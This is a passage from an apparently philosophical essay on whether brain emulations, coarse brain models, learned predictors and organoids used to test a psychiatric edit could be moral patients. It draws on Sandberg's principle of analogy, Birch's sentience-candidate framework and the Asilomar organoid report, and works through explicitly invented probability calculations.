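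"Person" is also narrower than "moral patient". A mouse is not a person in Yudkowsky's sense, but it can suffer. A nonperson predicate could correctly clear an emulation of a frightened mouse, so the clinic would need a stricter test that never cleared any moral patient.

### Precaution without a test

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a rule that needs no test, which he calls a principle of analogy. According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, the rule is that researchers should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg gives the example that if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, the same cruel impulse is present in pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail. He does not expect agreement on whether software can suffer, and recommends erring on the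 side of safety, for example by giving emulated animals virtual painkillers.

The rule is easy to apply to animals, because laboratories already have standards for them. Applying it to the woman removes most of the reason for having an emulation, since the clinic could do nothing to the emulation that it could not do to her. Virtual painkillers would not help, because the clinic wants to measure her fear. Sandberg, quoted in BioEdge, adds that if doctors may not switch off a human patient in some condition, they may not switch off an emulation in the same condition, so emulated patients with no prospect of a cure could accumulate. A clinic whose edit ruined one copy's judgement would have to look after that copy.

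The principle of analogy gives less guidance about surrogates that are not emulations, because a coarse model reproduces little of the original and a learned predictor may reproduce only its outputs. An emulation that leaves out parts of the brain could be worse off than a complete one. Metzinger warned, in a passage quoted by Gizmodo, that the first conscious machines might have all kinds of deficits and also experience them.

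Jonathan Birch's framework in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) applies to every kind of surrogate. A system is a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. A system that falls short but might qualify after further research is an "investigation priority". In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) writes that regulators should ask whether a system is a candidate, an investigation priority or neither, instead of asking whether it is sentient.

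Birch applies this to neuron-by-neuron emulations. He counts adult insects, fish and mice as candidates, and thinks an emulation of one of them is also a candidate if it shows the behaviour that made the animal one. A worm is only an investigation priority, so a worm emulation would not yet be a candidate. He grants that sentience might depend on details too small to affect behaviour, but says we should not risk excluding emulations on that basis. By the same reasoning, a faithful emulation of the woman would certainly be a candidate.

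### Clear by the standards of medicine

*When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* (Birch, 2024) also gives "clearly" a workable meaning. Birch argues that scientists who disagree about sentience can still agree on which positions are reasonable. His range runs from the view that sentience requires brain mechanisms found only in primates to the view that midbrain structures are enough and that insects have something equivalent. He sets aside views outside this range, such as the idea that sentience requires language or that a spinal cord could be sentient by itself. He claims "moral certainty" in doing so, meaning enough confidence to act on when the stakes are grave, but does not claim to have refuted these views.

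Doctors already rely on this kind of certainty without having solved the problem of consciousness. A patient whose brainstem has irreversibly stopped working is not sentient on any view in Birch's range, and the law lets surgeons remove the patient's organs if the patient registered as a donor. By the same standard, a surrogate would clearly not be sentient if no reasonable view gave grounds for thinking it was.

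A coarse whole-brain model might qualify as clearly not a moral patient. It has no global workspace and does not monitor its own perceptions, so it lacks what two leading functionalist theories require for consciousness. Its small size alone would not rule out consciousness on these theories. Birch is troubled that engineers could probably build minimal versions of the structures these theories describe, which would imply that some very simple programs are conscious. However, the model's feedback loops could make it count as conscious on the weakest reading of recurrent processing theory.

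A learned predictor is harder to rule out as a moral patient, because training can produce internal structures that nobody designed, perhaps including some that the brain has. Birch therefore recommends looking inside a system for what he calls deep computational markers, such as a workspace that developed during training. He also recommends discounting any marker that a system or its designer may have learned to imitate, which would include the predictor's reports of fear.

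This standard depends on which theories people accept as reasonable. Birch excludes the strong version of integrated information theory, on which even a kidney organoid might have some form of consciousness. Lakhany raises a similar problem with biopsychism, the view that all living things are conscious. Birch's book accepts biopsychism as a reasonable position, but his criteria for candidates leave out plants and single-celled organisms. Lakhany argues that a framework open to biopsychism would make every living thing a candidate and so give no guidance, while one that admits only scientific evidence already favors some theories over others. This objection shows that Birch's framework is not neutral, but no workable standard could be. A clinic that had to satisfy every theory of consciousness could not even use bacteria, because biopsychism counts them as conscious.

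Research on a brain model doesn't have to stop just because we can't clearly rule out that the model is a moral patient. Birch's first principle is to avoid causing gratuitous suffering, which includes suffering that proportionate precautions would have prevented. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review, points out that this principle alone doesn't help when nobody knows what can suffer. Birch's second principle addresses this by treating it as reckless or negligent to create risks for a sentience candidate without considering which precautions would be proportionate. His third gives the decision to informed and inclusive bodies such as citizens' panels, which would ask whether a precaution is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent with other policies.

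Consistency could favour allowing clinical use of brain models, since a regulator that lets laboratories frighten mice would struggle to justify banning a coarse model that is much less likely to feel anything. Birch similarly argues that too much caution about organoids could prevent them from replacing animals in research. But he warns that unlimited experiments on sentient emulations could cause an explosion of suffering, and he proposes licences and codes of practice for companies whose work creates even a small risk of artificial sentience.

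### When the disorder is an experience

McKeown thinks that some research will have to accept the risk of causing suffering, and he gives the example of post-traumatic stress disorder. Researchers have exposed organoids to stress and measured the hormone cortisol, but cortisol readings don't capture how patients mistake harmless sights and sounds for danger. To model that, McKeown argues, researchers will need tissue that is connected to senses and can respond to the world, probably in the form of assembloids, which are several organoids joined together. Some therapies may even depend on causing such a system distress. An organoid simple enough to be unlikely to suffer is therefore limited in what it can reveal about suffering. McKeown concludes that researchers should go ahead because the benefit to patients outweighs the risk, though he concedes that critics can fairly accuse him of favouring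 his own species.

His argument applies directly to the woman, whose disorder is also a matter of how the world feels to her. But the fact that a disorder involves distress doesn't show that a good model of it must feel distress. Researchers can learn from a surrogate's distress only through its effects, such as avoidance, a racing heart or a changed decision. If a model can represent those effects without the feeling, it gives the clinic the same information. The argument is stronger for living tissue, where researchers cannot easily separate the effects from whatever produces them, than for software, where they can at least try.

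Research on living surrogates has no agreed test either. *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* reports the discussions of scientists, ethicists, lawyers and patient advocates at the Asilomar Conference in California in November 2025. The participants thought current organoids were unlikely to be sentient, because organoids have no sense organs, no body to regulate and none of the connections between thalamus and cortex that seem essential for consciousness in mammals. But some organoids now have one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee, and researchers increasingly regard bees as possibly sentient. International stem cell guidelines require only that researchers report laboratory work on organoids, however complex, and nobody keeps a central record of how much of this work there is.

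The report recommends that a broad group spend two to three years drafting practical guidelines, setting up monitoring of the field, producing material for the public and designing a permanent organisation. Participants suggested comparing organoids with animals whose capacities are known, watching for signs such as sustained brain rhythms, and defining combinations of size and function that would trigger a compulsory ethical review. The report leaves the thresholds to a parallel academic discussion and advises against delaying the guidelines until that discussion is settled. This approach suits a field where most work is far from any plausible threshold, but it would not suit the clinic, whose surrogate would be near one from the start.

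### Other grounds for moral status

Some philosophers ground moral status in something other than consciousness or sentience. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* distinguishes three broad approaches. Utilitarians give the most weight to the capacity for pleasure and pain, Kantians to the capacity to reason, and others also require certain social relationships. The paper argues that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status, so being artificial or made of silicon would not be a reason to disregard a surrogate.

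If only pleasure and pain matter morally, a system could be conscious without being a moral patient. For example, a surrogate might experience colour but never feel anything as good or bad. This is the one clear exception to premise 4, but it is little help to the clinic. A surrogate for mood models states that feel good or bad, so if it is conscious, some of its experiences probably matter morally.

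The Kantian approach could make it harder for the clinic to show that an emulation is not a moral patient. Integrated information theory implies that an emulation on a conventional computer would have almost no experience, but the emulation would still weigh reasons, make plans and object to interference. Someone who thinks that reasoning and goals are enough for moral status would count it as a patient anyway. A learned predictor is less likely to count as a patient on this view, because it can state what the woman would choose without making any choices of its own.

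Relationships are harder to assess in advance. If the woman's family spoke to her emulation every week and came to depend on it, then on a view that gives weight to social ties, people might owe it duties that did not exist when the clinic switched it on. The clinic can partly control this by keeping a surrogate away from anyone who might form such a bond. But isolating a surrogate so that nobody owes it anything looks objectionable if it has any other claim to moral status.

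### A calculation with invented numbers

To see how much depends on the meaning of "clearly", suppose the clinic divides its confidence among several theories. The probability that a surrogate is conscious is then

P = Σ (credence in a view × chance of consciousness given that view)

These numbers are invented. Suppose the clinic gives functionalism a credence of 0.4 and divides the other 0.6 among views on which no digital model is conscious. Suppose also that, if functionalism is true, a full emulation has a 0.9 chance of being conscious, a learned predictor 0.05 and a coarse whole-brain model 0.02. The table shows each surrogate's overall probability of being conscious and how useful it might be.

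| Surrogate | Chance if functionalism is true | Overall probability | What it might predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse whole-brain model | 0.02 | 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 | The direction of the change in anxiety, and perhaps its size |
| Learned predictor | 0.05 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 | The size of the change, and side effects like those in its training data |
| Full emulation | 0.9 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | All of these, and her considered judgement |

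If "clearly not conscious" means a probability below 1 in 10,000, all three models fail, and even the coarse one is at 80 times the limit. To pass, a surrogate's chance of being conscious on the functionalist view would have to be below 1 in 4,000 (0.0001 ÷ 0.4 = 0.00025). Nobody has evidence precise enough to distinguish that from 1 in 50.

The result also depends on the other views giving the model zero chance of consciousness. If one of them had a credence of 0.3 and gave a model a 1 in 1,000 chance, it would add 0.0003, which alone is three times the limit. A very strict limit therefore rejects almost everything, for reasons that have little to do with the surrogate.

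A limit of 1 in 100 would admit only the coarse model. A limit of 1 in 20 would also admit the learned predictor, and if that predictor were informative about side effects, the argument's conclusion would be false for that question. The emulation, at 0.36, would exceed any limit low enough to count as "clearly" not a moral patient. The conclusion is therefore firm for considered judgement, where only an emulation seems likely to be good enough, but for the easier questions it depends on the chosen limit.

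The calculation covers only the chance that a surrogate is conscious, not how much it could lose if it is. An emulation of the woman could feel dread and remember a life, whereas a conscious coarse model might have only the simplest experience. The calculation also leaves out other grounds for moral status. Suppose the clinic assigns a probability of 0.1 to the view that reasoning and goals are enough for moral status without experience. If the emulation certainly has both, and the truth of this view is independent of whether the emulation is conscious, the probability that it is a patient rises from 0.36 to 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.1, or about 0.42. The coarse model has no goals, so its probability stays the same.

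### Ten thousand runs

The clinic would run a surrogate many times, to try different strengths of the edit in different situations. Suppose it runs the coarse model 10,000 times, and each run has a 0.008 chance of being conscious. These chances are not independent, because the uncertainty is mostly about whether functionalism is true and whether a program of this design is conscious, and the answers are the same for every run. So there is roughly a 99.2% chance that none of the runs is conscious and a 0.8% chance that all 10,000 are. If the runs were independent, at least one conscious run would be practically certain.

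On either assumption the expected number of conscious runs is 80, so more runs raise the stakes, but they don't spread the risk. An insurer with 10,000 separate customers can predict its losses fairly well, but the clinic will cause either no suffering or a great deal, and it can't learn which from the first 9,999 runs.

Some surrogates might be conscious in some runs but not others. If functionalism is true, for example, the learned predictor might be conscious only in the 5% of runs where a hard question triggers an unusual pattern of processing. Over 10,000 runs, at least one would then almost certainly be conscious if functionalism is true. Given a 0.4 probability that it is, the overall chance of at least one conscious run would be about 0.4, compared with 0.02 if the runs were either all conscious or all not. The expected number of conscious runs would be 200 in both cases. A clinic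 that quotes a probability of consciousness therefore has to say whether it means the chance that the design is conscious or the share of runs that are.

Cutting the number of runs from 10,000 to 100 would reduce the expected harm a hundredfold, but it would leave the coarse model's probability at 0.008. Limiting the number of runs is therefore a sensible precaution under Birch's framework, which weighs risks against benefits, but it can't make a surrogate clearly not a patient.

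### Combining partial surrogates

The clinic might use several limited models instead of a full emulation, such as a simulation of an amygdala circuit, a coarse whole-brain model and a statistical model of risky choices. Suppose a sound test shows that each one is not a moral patient.

If the clinic runs three models separately, and each has a 0.008 chance of being conscious, the chance that any of them is conscious is at most the sum, 0.024. That limit doesn't apply to a system made by joining them. A single simulated neuron is a very safe case, but a full emulation is 86 billion of them connected together. If joining systems that pass a test always produced a system that passes, any test that cleared one neuron would also have to clear the emulation. The clinic would therefore need to test the joined system itself.

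Birch proposes a "brainstem rule", under which an organoid becomes a sentience candidate if it develops or connects to a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that regulates arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking. A piece of cortical tissue that was not a candidate could therefore become part of one if researchers attached it to such a structure. The Asilomar report describes assembloids in which signals already pass in sequence through several organoids. Most assembloids now join two to four types of organoid, and scientists at the meeting saw nothing to prevent larger ones.

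In software, how much it matters that the models are joined depends on how they exchange data. In the simplest arrangement, the amygdala simulation finishes and passes one number to the next model, which passes another to the third, and nothing flows back. This adds little reason to suspect consciousness, but it can give the wrong answer. Suppose that each unit of fear adds 0.5 units of vigilance, each unit of vigilance adds 0.5 units of fear, and the edit directly lowers fear by 1. A single pass through the models predicts that vigilance falls by 0.5. In the woman, lower vigilance would reduce her fear further, until fear had fallen by 1.33 and vigilance by 0.67.

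The clinic can fix this by sending results back and forth between the models. A second round predicts that vigilance falls by 0.625, and a third predicts 0.656, which is nearly right. To predict her considered judgement, though, the models would have to exchange memories, fears and reasons repeatedly, which would bring them close to forming a global workspace. The clinic can therefore combine models to predict the size of an effect and some side effects at low risk, but the risk returns when the models interact closely enough to deliberate as she would.

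People could do some of the joining instead. If clinicians read the three sets of results and weigh them, the deliberation happens in existing minds and creates no new moral patient. The woman can also read that the edit would probably halve her fear and might make her less careful with strangers, and say whether she would accept that. Consent requires her answer as she is now, but to learn what she would say after the edit, the clinic would have to ask something that reasons as she would then.
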